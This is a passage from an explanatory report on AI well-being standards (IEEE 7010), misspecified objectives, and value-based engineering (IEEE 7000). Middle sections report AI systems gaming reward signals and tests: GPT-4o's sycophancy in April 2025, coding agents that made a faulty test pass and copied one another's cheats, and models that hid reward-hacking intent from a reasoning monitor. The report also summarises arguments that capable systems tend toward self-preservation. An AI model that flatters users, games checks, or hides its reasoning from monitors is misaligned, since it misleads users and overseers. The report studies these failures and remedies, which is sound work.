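Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to attribute a change in well-being to a particular product, but they argue that companies should improve their methods rather than abandon assessment. This is reasonable as long as companies don't overstate their results. The care home's −0.2 is a good reason to ask users what has gone wrong, but it doesn't prove that the robots did harm. A company that published only the rise of 0.3 would mislead its customers.

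Surveys are also slow. A software company may update a chatbot several times in the six months between two surveys, so the results can describe a product that no longer exists. Usage data arrives faster, but it shares the weakness of the video service's minutes, since eight hours a day with a robot could mean delight or desperation. A company could use the logs as an early warning and surveys to find out what they mean. The Initiative wants developers to monitor well-being throughout a system's life, and suggests letting users limit their own use of a product if it leads to sustained stress or isolation. (It also proposes using well-being indicators as training goals, which the next section discusses.)

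IEEE 7010 has no pass mark. A company can complete every activity, find that its robots make people lonelier, and keep selling them while truthfully saying that it carried out the assessment. Schiff and colleagues explain that the document is only a recommended practice because the field still needs a better understanding of AI's impacts. A single threshold would make little sense for both a care robot and a self-driving car. However, each company also picks its own indicators, so a care home can't easily use the results to compare two robots. That falls short of the "unifying, cross-sector metrics" that IEEE (2020) promised when it announced the document. A company could make its assessment more demanding by agreeing in advance with residents and staff what result would lead it to withdraw the product.

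The developer assesses its own product and has an interest in the outcome. It picks the comparison group, words any new questions and decides what to publish. Schiff and colleagues note that following a standard can show good faith and reduce a company's liability, which gives companies a reason to do the assessment but not necessarily to do it well. The safeguards are consultation and openness. The Initiative suggests that companies appoint an ombudsman or other lead person for well-being, and report expected and actual outcomes so that third parties can judge them. But an ombudsman employed by the company cannot replace an outside assessor, and the company can withhold results it dislikes. ISO/IEC 42005, a later and more general standard on AI impact assessment, is also guidance that organisations apply to themselves.

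Finally, people can use well-being figures to excuse violations of rights. The Initiative itself raises this objection, citing governments that carry out ethnic cleansing to preserve a national culture or imprison journalists for the sake of stability. It notes that people abuse GDP in the same way. It answers that human rights are "the floor, and not the ceiling" for developers. If the care home's robots secretly recorded conversations in bedrooms, that would be unacceptable however much life satisfaction rose.

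Treating human rights as a floor is sound, but the design of IEEE 7010 makes it easy to forget to do so. The standard puts the human rights indicators in the domain of government, on the same dashboard as all the others. A reader who sees one red entry among many green ones may conclude that the system is doing well overall. To treat rights as a floor, a company would have to check them separately before looking at any averages.

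### Who has used it

In 2020, Schiff and colleagues wrote that there were no examples or case studies of IEEE 7010 in use yet. A preprint of their paper includes hypothetical cases about self-driving cars and healthcare robots. Documented uses are still few. The two that are easy to find are both in education, and neither reports a measured effect on anyone's well-being.

*Investigating the Well-being Impacts of Educational Technologies Supported by Learning Analytics* (2021) applies the first phase of the procedure to a set of educational technologies. This phase can identify likely effects, but a developer needs the later phases to learn whether people's lives have changed.

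AI-ALOE has committed to following IEEE 7010 in its work on AI tools for adult learners. Its team, led by Michael Hoffmann of Georgia Tech, plans to consult users and other affected people once a first version or prototype of a tool exists, and accepts that their feedback could stop the tool's development. This is only a statement of intent, though it goes further than most corporate promises.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists IEEE 7010, but a listing does not show that anyone has used the standard. Companies may have done assessments without publishing them. Still, without a published case that follows an assessment from baseline data to a changed product, there is no public evidence that the procedure makes users better off.

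### Revisions and companion projects

The 2020 text is still current. The IEEE lists it as active and free to read, and shows no current project for the working group that wrote it. A standard loses its active status after ten years without a revision, so the IEEE will have to revise this one by 2030 to keep it active.

A companion project, P7010.1, began in November 2021. According to IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)*, it will recommend how to apply IEEE 7010 to corporate social and environmental targets and to the UN's development goals. It will identify well-recognised indicators but set no metrics of its own, so it won't supply the missing pass mark. Minutes from IEEE (2025) show that a single motion in September 2025 sought more time for 32 unfinished projects, including P7010.1.

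The IEEE also runs a group that aims to continue the work under the name "flourishing", meaning human well-being and the social and ecological conditions that sustain it. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* describes plans for recommended indicators, practical guides and proposals to extend IEEE 7010. The group also invites people to join pilot projects, which could produce the first complete case study, but the description includes no pilot results.

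## What does the guidance say about AI that optimises the wrong measure?

The guidance recognises that an AI system can do harm by optimising a poor measure of what people want, but most of its advice on preventing this is general or voluntary. The first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, in 2016, had a chapter that dealt with the problem. The 2019 edition left that chapter out and proposed adding well-being to the measures that a system optimises. This works only while the well-being measure stays accurate. In its risk framework, NIST warns about gamed metrics, but mainly about the metrics people use to assess a system.

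### The 2016 chapter on highly capable AI

An objective function is a formula that gives each outcome a score, and a system optimises it by looking for the outcome that scores highest. For the video service in the first section, the score is minutes watched. In version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE Global Initiative warned that a system with a wrong or imprecise objective function could behave in undesirable ways, and that the danger grows as systems become more capable. This happened with the video service's recommender as it improved.

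Several of the chapter's examples of failure come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. In one, a system gains control of its reward channel, the route by which it receives its score. For instance, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera shows no dirt can score well by covering the camera. The other failures can occur even when the objective is right. A system may meet conditions unlike those it learned in, or try something dangerous while still learning.

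The chapter also repeats an argument by Omohundro and Bostrom that sufficiently capable systems will tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves, even if nobody writes these aims into the objective function, unless it explicitly counts against such behaviour. For example, a recommender that maximises minutes watched over the coming year adds no minutes while it is switched off, so staying on raises its score. The committee supported these warnings with theoretical arguments and cited no incidents.

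### What "safe by design" means

The Initiative expected developers to find it hard to add safety to a highly capable system late in its development. It drew an analogy with the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. This saved memory but made programs vulnerable to buffer overflow attacks, in which an attacker supplies more data than the program has room for. The designers might have avoided the problem if they had thought about security from the beginning.

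The Initiative therefore recommended that potentially dangerous systems be "safe by design", meaning that if everything goes according to plan, the other safety precautions should turn out to be unnecessary. A system with strong incentives to manipulate its operators does not qualify, even if limits on its actions prevent it from doing so. Developers should still use isolated test environments, monitors and tripwires, but as fail-safes, not as the first line of defence. By this standard, a video service that turns off autoplay at midnight has only added a precaution, because its recommender would still score higher by keeping viewers awake.

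Systems should also be "corrigible", meaning that operators can shut them down and modify them, and the systems help or at least don't resist. The Initiative recommended review boards of impartial experts who would follow a project from the start. The boards would agree in advance which events trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself or resisting correction. Researchers who think their lab is neglecting safety should be able to tell the wider research community without fear of retaliation.

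Safety by design is good advice, but the chapter gives no method for achieving it. To remove a system's incentive to do harm, developers need an objective that matches what people want, and the original problem is that they don't have one. The committee mostly asked research teams to work on this. An auditor could check whether a company has a review board, but could hardly check whether its engineers have the "safety mindset" that the chapter recommends.

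Version 2 still included the chapter. In the first edition, the IEEE Global Initiative said the chapter could appear later in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication, once it had completed its review. None of the fourteen standards projects listed in the first edition is about misspecified objectives, although the one on fail-safe design comes fairly close. The well-being chapter lists "existential risk and super intelligence" last among the issues for developers to consider.

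### Adding well-being to the objective

The well-being chapter of the first edition instead suggests addressing poor objectives by writing measures of well-being into a system as "auxiliary objectives", which developers could weight and combine with its other goals. The Initiative gives the example of an educational tool that optimises learning outcomes but also takes account of how students are doing socially and emotionally. This goes further than the procedure in IEEE 7010, in which people use well-being measures to judge a product, because the system itself would pursue them.

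The simplest way to combine two goals is a weighted sum. Give well-being a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and give engagement the rest:

total score = (1 − *w*) × engagement + *w* × well-being

In an invented example, the video service is choosing between design A, which scores 100 on engagement and 60 on well-being, and design B, which scores 130 and 40. If well-being has weight *w* and engagement has weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 100 − 40*w* and B's is 130 − 90*w*, so A wins only if *w* is above 0.6. With a weight of 0.5, the company could truthfully announce that well-being makes up half of its objective and still choose B.

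The threshold of 0.6 also depends on the units. If the company divided its engagement scores by ten, so that A scored 10 and B scored 13, A would win at any weight above about 0.13. Outsiders therefore learn very little from a published weight unless they also know the scales. The Initiative refers developers to established engineering methods for weighting and combining objectives, but no engineering method can determine how much viewing time a good night's sleep is worth.

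Design C inflates the survey answers. Just after a funny clip, it prompts viewers to say how they feel, but it never prompts those still watching at two in the morning. C scores 130 on engagement and 70 on measured well-being, but its viewers' true well-being is 30.

| Weight on well-being | A | B | C as measured | C with true well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 85 | 100 | 80 |
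| 0.8 | 68 | 58 | 82 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |

C beats A at every weight. Its lead is 30 − 20*w*, which is still 10 points when only well-being counts (*w* = 1). A higher weight also makes distortion more rewarding, because inflating the survey by 40 points adds 40*w* to the total.

A minimum standard would not solve this, because rejecting every design with measured well-being below 50 would rule out B but not C. To rule out C, the company needs evidence the system cannot influence, such as interviews with a random sample of viewers. The Initiative says that some aspects of well-being are hard to quantify, and that developers are most likely to notice them by talking to the people affected.

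Networked products could spread such an error quickly. The Initiative describes how humanoid robots like Pepper share usage data so that an action found useful on one robot can improve all the others. It presents this as an opportunity to improve well-being, provided the owners consent. But if the finding came from a survey like C's, every robot would repeat the same mistake.

### Goodhart's law

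Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Design C is an extreme case of this. A milder version involves no manipulation.

Suppose the video service tests a large number of designs. The measured score *M* of each design is its true value *V* plus a random error *E*:

*M* = *V* + *E*

Assume that *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, and that the errors average zero. If a design's measured score is *d* points above the average, its true value can be expected to lie above the average by

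*d* × variance of *V* ÷ (variance of *V* + variance of *E*)

When the two variances are equal, this comes to *d*/2. A design that scores 4 points above average is therefore expected to be only 2 points better than average. The other 2 points are luck, because the designs with the highest scores tend to be those with positive errors. A company that picks its top-scoring design and advertises the full 4 points will usually disappoint its customers.

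More data reduces this kind of error. If the company averages four independent surveys of each design, the error variance falls to a quarter, and a design that scores 4 above average has an expected true value 3.2 above average. Even with a single survey, the top scorer is the best choice, because a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

Neither point holds for design C. The system creates the error by choosing whom to ask and when, so the error is not random. Four surveys run the same way would all put well-being at about 70. Random error makes the benefits of optimisation smaller than they look, but an error that the system can influence may lead a company to choose the design that is worst for its viewers.

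### NIST, ISO/IEC and the European draft

NIST's 2023 framework is more direct than the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* about the weaknesses of metrics. It notes a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. It also warns that organisations may oversimplify or game a measurement, or overlook differences between affected groups. *AI Risk Measurement Challenges*, an unofficial summary, lists this among seven challenges, along with the gap between laboratory results and real use.

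In a public comment on the framework's second draft, Custis encouraged NIST to include a caution about oversimplified metrics. Custis cited research on child welfare, where tracking cases by a single metric can erase critical detail, and also warned that once institutions express "impacts" as metrics, they may bend them to suit their own needs and so miss real harms.

NIST asks organisations to keep checking whether their metrics are appropriate, and to involve assessors who did not build the system. This advice is sensible but voluntary, and it concerns the metrics people use to assess risk. Developers would have to extend it themselves to the score a system optimises, which is where design C went wrong.

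ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in safety-related functions, cover related subjects. Neither can require a developer to check whether a system scores well on its measure without achieving the intended goal, because the first is guidance and the second is a technical report.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228 would require providers to set objective criteria for the risks they accept, but it would not specify what level of risk is acceptable. The draft's public sample contains only the contents list, the scope and some of the definitions, and it mentions neither proxy objectives nor gamed metrics. The full draft, which is on sale, has clauses on testing, risk control and collecting information after release, and an annex with examples of hazards. Those sections might cover the subject.

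Some of the draft's definitions already matter for proxy objectives. It defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is whatever the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If the video service states that its recommender helps people find programmes they will be glad to have watched, minutes watched are weak evidence of performance, but if it states that the recommender increases viewing time, design C performs very well. A provider that states a more ambitious purpose therefore faces a harder test.

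Under the draft, providers should also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means uses that go against the intended purpose because of how people behave or how other systems interact with the product. A recommender that inflates its own survey results wouldn't obviously count, since nobody is using it wrongly. The provider would have to notice the problem in a separate step, when it identifies the system's risk-related characteristics.

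### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

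OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened. During training, OpenAI rates the model's responses using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce highly rated ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

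This is another example of the weighted sum. Suppose an honest reply scores 10 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 8 and 9. The honest reply scores higher on the primary signal alone. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 17 to 15, even though nobody has changed the primary signal or decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI put the positive user data ahead of their doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behaviour discourage it.

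The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had used to train the update. Flattery that earns a thumbs-up in training will probably earn one in the trial as well.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user data looks good. It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

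All the evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI. The company called it an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the feedback signal from that of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data. It also gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. Still, the explanation reflects poorly on OpenAI, so the company had no obvious reason to invent it.

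### AI agents that copied each other's cheating

Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The agents were language models that could read and write files, run tests and submit code.

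Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write special cases for the test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass, for instance with a line of code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

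When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record but did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence was enough to make many agents pursue the proxy (passing the tests) at the expense of the goal (correct code).

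The cheating then spread. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated.

Vaid tried several ways to stop the spread:

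| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| The same note (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 95% | 81% |
| A warning from an honest agent, when the cheat had no label | 64% | 21% |
| Warnings in networks of 256 agents, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

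The timing of the warning had a large effect. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning when the record marked it as accepted.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Continued cheating therefore seems to depend on what is in an agent's immediate context, at least in these experiments, which never changed the models' weights.

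The experiments have limits. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, fourteen of the seventeen experiments used a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain this, but notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A company can't assume that a model that behaved well in one setting will do so in another.

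### Which remedies would have helped

Both the 2016 draft and the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* recommend the ability to reverse a decision. This ability helped OpenAI, which began to withdraw its update four days after starting to release it. However, a company can withdraw a system only after someone notices a problem. Flattery is fairly easy to spot, but the users of design C would not know that the survey was misleading. Reversal was also less effective among Vaid's agents, most of which still copied a cheat after reading that an audit had overturned its acceptance.

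The first edition's weighted objectives would not have been enough for OpenAI and could have made things worse. The company had already added a measure of what users like, and that measure was probably part of the problem. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is an improvement, because users then have time to see the results of bad advice before they rate it, but they can still stay satisfied with flattery for years.

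Vaid's results support the 2016 advice to treat monitors as fail-safes. The AI reviewer made almost no mistakes, yet about a third of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. Changing the conditions that made cheating attractive worked better. Few agents cheated when there was no sentence about acceptance and no earlier cheat to copy.

None of the trigger events that the 2016 chapter suggests for its review boards would have applied to the ChatGPT update, because the model had not far exceeded expectations, rapidly improved itself or resisted correction. A board might still have been useful if it could delay a release because of testers' doubts. NIST's advice to keep checking the metrics themselves fits the case better. A simple comparison of OpenAI's principles with its list of evaluations would have shown that the company had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it.

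Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests hidden from the agents. This resembles interviewing viewers whom design C cannot select. The idea is promising, but Vaid did not test it. Code that solves the problem correctly but cheats on one input would pass the hidden tests unless they included that input with the right answer.

Companies also have to keep such checks out of training. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor that read a model's written reasoning could detect reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept reward hacking, but their written reasoning no longer showed an intent to do so. Similarly, if OpenAI trained its models to score well on the sycophancy evaluations it has promised to add to its release process, a good score would no longer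 be reliable evidence that a model doesn't flatter its users.

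## How are human values turned into engineering requirements?

To build a value such as autonomy or respect into a product, engineers have to work out what it means for particular people using a particular system, and then write down something that the system or the company must do. One approach, in *Ethically Aligned Design*, is to give machines the norms of the community they work in. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard, instead gives project teams steps for turning a value into a testable requirement. Early studies suggest that these steps help people think of more values and possible harms, but there is much less evidence that the resulting products are better.

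### Norms instead of values

The IEEE Global Initiative doubts that programmers can give a machine anything that corresponds directly to "security" or "fairness", since it is unclear what values are. It suggests embedding norms instead, because researchers can observe norms in people's behaviour and programmers can write them as obligations and prohibitions. Even a simple norm needs some interpretation. For example, if a robot must not stand too close to people, someone has to specify the distance in centimetres.

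Developers first identify the norms, then implement them and evaluate the result. Laws are easy to identify because governments publish them. To identify unwritten norms, developers need to do research where the system will work, such as in a nursing home, and should include vulnerable groups as well as the dominant one. The Initiative considers a universal set of norms unrealistic, but it also advises against tailoring a machine entirely to its owner. For example, a patient may decide how often a care robot checks on him but should not be able to make it insult other ethnic groups.

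Programmers can implement norms by writing explicit rules, which cover only the situations they foresaw, or by letting the system learn from examples, which makes its behaviour harder to constrain. A hybrid system might learn how to act but pass each proposed action through a "gateway" that checks it against fixed rules.

Evaluators then test the system against the norms people hold for machines, which can differ from those they hold for each other. For example, people expect a robot worker, but not a human one, to work without regular breaks. Evaluators also need to check for bias. One passport system rejected an Asian man's photo because it classified his eyes as closed.

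### When norms conflict or change

Sometimes no available action satisfies every norm. The Initiative says that the norm against harming people usually outranks the norm against lying, and that a community's norms outrank a user's preferences. Many other priorities depend on the situation, so a fixed ranking is not enough. Developers should study how people resolve such conflicts and how they expect a machine to resolve them. The system should document its decisions.

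The hardest case is a community whose own norms are racist or sexist. The Initiative says the community "may have to be persuaded" to accept a system that follows international law instead. It adds that this may take new democratic processes but does not describe them, so it is unclear who would decide.

Norms also change, as they did when people began using mobile phones in public. A system could keep up by tracking how people behave, asking when it is unsure and responding to correction. But a system that learns from everyone it interacts with can also learn bad norms, so the Initiative wants users and community representatives to have a say in changes to its norms. The Initiative also recommends a fail-safe that enforces a few strict rules, can shut the system down and never learns while in operation.

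The chapter on design methods focuses on company practices rather than the technology itself. It warns that engineers tend to leave social questions to the legal department. It recommends ethical reviews at fixed points in a project, such as between prototype and release. Warning signs, such as data about children, should be agreed in advance. Companies could also appoint a "Chief Values Officer", as long as other staff don't treat ethics as that person's job alone. The chapter offers no universal procedure because organisations differ so much, but it refers readers to the project that became IEEE 7000.

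### The five processes of IEEE 7000

The IEEE approved the standard in June 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. IEEE (2021) describes it as relevant to organisations of all sizes and types. The five processes have these names in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022):

| Process | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Concept of Operations and Context Exploration | Describes the system, its setting and the people it might affect |
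| Ethical Values Elicitation and Prioritization | Collects values and possible harms, then ranks the values |
| Ethical Requirements Definition | Turns the values into requirements |
| Ethical Risk-Based Design | Looks for threats to each requirement and designs safeguards |
| Transparency Management | Keeps a record that others can follow |

The method is also known as value-based engineering. Its main developer is Sarah Spiekermann of Vienna University of Economics and Business, who was vice-chair of the working group. The fullest accounts are *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) and *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022). Both authors worked on the standard, so they are explaining and promoting their own method.

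Spiekermann and Winkler start from values because norms can be bad. For example, politicians might make total transparency a norm so they can watch citizens. A team should therefore ask which value a norm serves before adopting it.

### Collecting and ranking values

Suppose a company is planning an app that reminds people to take their medicines and alerts a relative when they miss a dose. The team first describes who would use the app, where, and what data would go to whom. The description includes the main suppliers, because users will blame the app if the company that stores its data gets hacked. The team also lists people who would never open the app but could be affected by it, such as relatives, pharmacists and doctors.

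A specialist called a Value Lead then helps the team and representatives of these groups to answer three questions, each based on an ethical theory:

1. Utilitarianism: what good and bad effects would the system have if very many people used it?
2. Virtue ethics: how might it change people's character in the long run?
3. Duty ethics: which principles does it affect that are important enough to preserve in society?

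Answers to the utilitarian question might include fewer missed doses and more anxious relatives. Answers to the question about character might include users no longer keeping track of their own pills, or a daughter who starts acting like a supervisor. Under duty ethics, someone might insist that adults may refuse medicine without explaining why. If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on it.

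Value Leads are supposed to keep existing lists of values out of this stage, since such lists can omit values that matter for a particular product. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of how two voice assistants responded to the message "I am so sad" in 2017. Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun. The developers were in effect choosing between compassion and toughness, and neither value is on the usual lists.

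They also describe students who assessed an app that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main issue. A second group, which had not read the list, talked to customers in the shop and found that they cared most about getting help quickly. The comparison doesn't show that lists distort people's judgement, because the second group had also met the customers.

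The Value Lead groups the answers into "core values", each of which has several "value qualities", the concrete forms that value takes in this setting. People rarely name every aspect of a value. Patients, for example, may mention secrecy but not the right to move their data to another service. The team then uses law and philosophy to fill the gaps.

Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using seven criteria. These include whether the system is good for society, whether the company uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider existing ethical guidelines, and the ranking must stay within the law. In the fashion shop, these considerations would move privacy back up the ranking even if customers cared more about help.

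Following the philosopher Max Scheler, Spiekermann and Winkler argue that values have a natural order, so they don't regard ranking them as a trade-off. Respect, for instance, ranks above efficiency because respect is good in itself. This order helps when a company is tempted to sacrifice a higher value for a lower one. It is less helpful for the medication app, where autonomy and health are both good in themselves and conflict whenever a user chooses to skip a dose.

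### From "autonomy" to a test

Suppose the team ranks health first and autonomy second. One quality of autonomy is that users control who learns about their missed doses. The team turns this into an "ethical value requirement", which can apply to the product or the organisation and should, where possible, include a testable threshold.

Next, the team asks what could stop the requirement from being met and designs a control for each threat. If a failure could seriously harm people or break the law, the team also rates the possible damage, chooses controls to match and records the risk that remains. The medication app would need these extra steps because it handles health data and a missing alert could be dangerous.

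The team numbers each link in the chain and enters it in a "Value Register". One chain might look like this:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Core value (1) | Autonomy |
| Value quality (1.1) | Users control who learns about their missed doses |
| Ethical value requirement (1.1.1) | A user shall be able to stop alerts to any person, alone and without giving a reason |
| Threat | The relative who set up the app turns the alerts back on |
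| Technical control | Only the user's own PIN can turn alerts on |
| Organisational control | Helpline staff refuse requests from relatives to restore alerts |
| Test | At least 18 of 20 users over 70 stop the alerts within a minute, unaided, and the app sends none afterwards |

An inspector can start from the PIN and trace it back to the value it protects. If the company later removes the PIN because too many users forget it, the register should show which requirement the change affects and who agreed to it.

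The test covers much less than the original value. A user might pass it easily and still leave the alerts on because stopping them would upset his daughter. The test also doesn't cover a user who stops the alerts, misses three doses and becomes seriously ill. The team would need another requirement for that case, perhaps that the app explain the risk before stopping the alerts. The ranking alone doesn't determine how forceful the explanation should be.

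### A telemedicine company that ignored a warning

The best-documented case is a small telemedicine company. It planned to let patients speak by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the company's business plan contained 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The three ethical questions produced 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms. Sorting these into 14 core values took several days.

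These totals probably include many repeats. In their later article, Spiekermann and Winkler count 63 positive values and 54 distinct harms for a Viennese telemedicine start-up, which appears to be the same company. They write that innovation management students identified these values and harms.

The most original ideas came from the question about character, including the idea that doctors who rate each other might become competitive and dishonest. The researchers recommended putting knowledge first and turning the service into a platform where doctors help each other with difficult cases. The chief executive chose equal access for patients instead, and didn't want to hear that distrust among doctors could undermine his business. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations and dropped the ratings after they declined to cooperate.

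The analysis had identified a real problem, and acting on it would have saved the company time. But the company changed the product because of the associations' refusal. It is also unclear how many of the other predicted harms would have occurred, so the case doesn't show how accurate the method is. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that companies should start the analysis before they have settled on a business model.

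In another case, the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told Spiekermann that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. This is encouraging, but it is one manager's opinion, and he gave it to the method's main developer.

### Seventy-one students and three products

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the three ethical questions with product roadmapping, in which companies plan features around new technology, competitors and customers' needs. The participants were 71 master's students of information systems in Vienna. Twelve worked on an app for bike couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 35, in 18 teams, on a telemedicine system. They all made a roadmap first, then had six hours of teaching on the ethical theories and answered the three questions.

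The averages below are per student, or per team for telemedicine. The researchers counted an idea from the ethical questions only if it was not already in that student's or team's roadmap.

| Measure | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Types of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The two methods also produced different kinds of ideas. In the roadmaps, 62% of the value ideas were technical, such as ease of use. Of the value ideas from the ethical questions, 51% concerned individuals, such as a loss of control, and only 5% were technical. About 1% of the value ideas from the ethical questions concerned the environment, and none from the roadmaps did.

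The difference in harms identified is less impressive than it looks, because the ethical questions asked for harms and the roadmap instructions did not. The students also answered three sets of ethical questions after making only one roadmap, and by then they knew the product better. A fairer test would give a second group the same amount of time and ask only what could go wrong. Nobody built the products, so the study measured ideas, not their effects. Still, a roadmap that mentions no harms is a poor basis for a children's toy with a microphone, and a few hours of structured questions is a quick way to improve it.

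### Dropped values and missing people

The company's executives approve the ranking of values, so they can put a value that is expensive to implement near the bottom. The telemedicine company had a budget for only five people and was considering selling patients' diagnosis data. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that their method is likely to raise development costs, and that many investors won't like it.

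Spiekermann and Winkler's main safeguard is personal responsibility. Executives sign the priorities they choose, and engineers sign for the risks they accept. If nobody wants to sign, the team should reconsider the decision. Stakeholders should broadly support the ranking, and the team must consider not building the product. These rules make it harder to drop a value quietly, but a signature deters people only if they expect somebody to read what they signed. Spiekermann and Winkler want companies to publish a short statement of their priorities, while the full register is for project managers and later auditors.

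Stakeholders may also be unrepresentative. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend including critics, campaign groups that speak for minorities, and people from every region where the company will sell the product. They concede that such people may be hard to recruit and may need payment. Even with a well-chosen group, a team can overlook important values if it treats the most frequently mentioned ones as the core ones, as happened in the telemedicine case. If one participant in twenty has a violent husband, her fear that he will use the medication app to monitor her may come up only once. The Value Lead is supposed to notice such a comment and give it more weight, so the process depends heavily on the judgement of one person, who will usually work for the company.

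It is hard to tell whether a finished system has achieved its intended values. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend collecting users' experiences, but they also argue that a documented effort to follow the method can show that a system is ethical. A good register shows only that the engineers were careful. To learn whether users feel more in control, the company would need the kind of evidence IEEE 7010 recommends.

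### Systems that learn their behaviour

IEEE 7000 is meant for all kinds of products, including AI systems, and has an annex on controlling them. But according to its scope statement (ISO/IEC/IEEE), it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. This matters little for the PIN, because a programmer can write the rule and check that it works, but it would matter much more if the company added a language model that talks to users about their medicines.

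Suppose the team requires that the model never pressure a user who has decided to skip a dose. Developers cannot program this behaviour directly into the model. They can train the model towards it, and some publish the values they want their models to have, but they then have to test samples of what it does. If 1,000 test conversations contain no pressure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 100,000 conversations a day, that would be up to about 300 failures a day, even if the test conversations resembled real ones. The IEEE Global Initiative likewise advises evaluators to express less confidence in results from sampled scenarios than in a mathematical proof.

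Many AI systems also have no single context of use. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of computer vision, which can detect cancer or guide a military drone. They advise teams to begin the analysis when they train or adapt a general system for a known industry, and to keep monitoring the system for unexpected effects after release. The company behind the medication app could follow this advice, but the developer of the underlying language model would find it harder because customers may use the model for purposes the developer doesn't know about.

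The Initiative's hybrid design offers a partial solution. The company could use the model to generate the wording but leave the alerts to ordinary software, which would send none without the user's permission, whatever the model produced. The user would still control who learns about a missed dose, though the model might nag him about it.

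## How did human oversight pass from guideline to law and technical standard?

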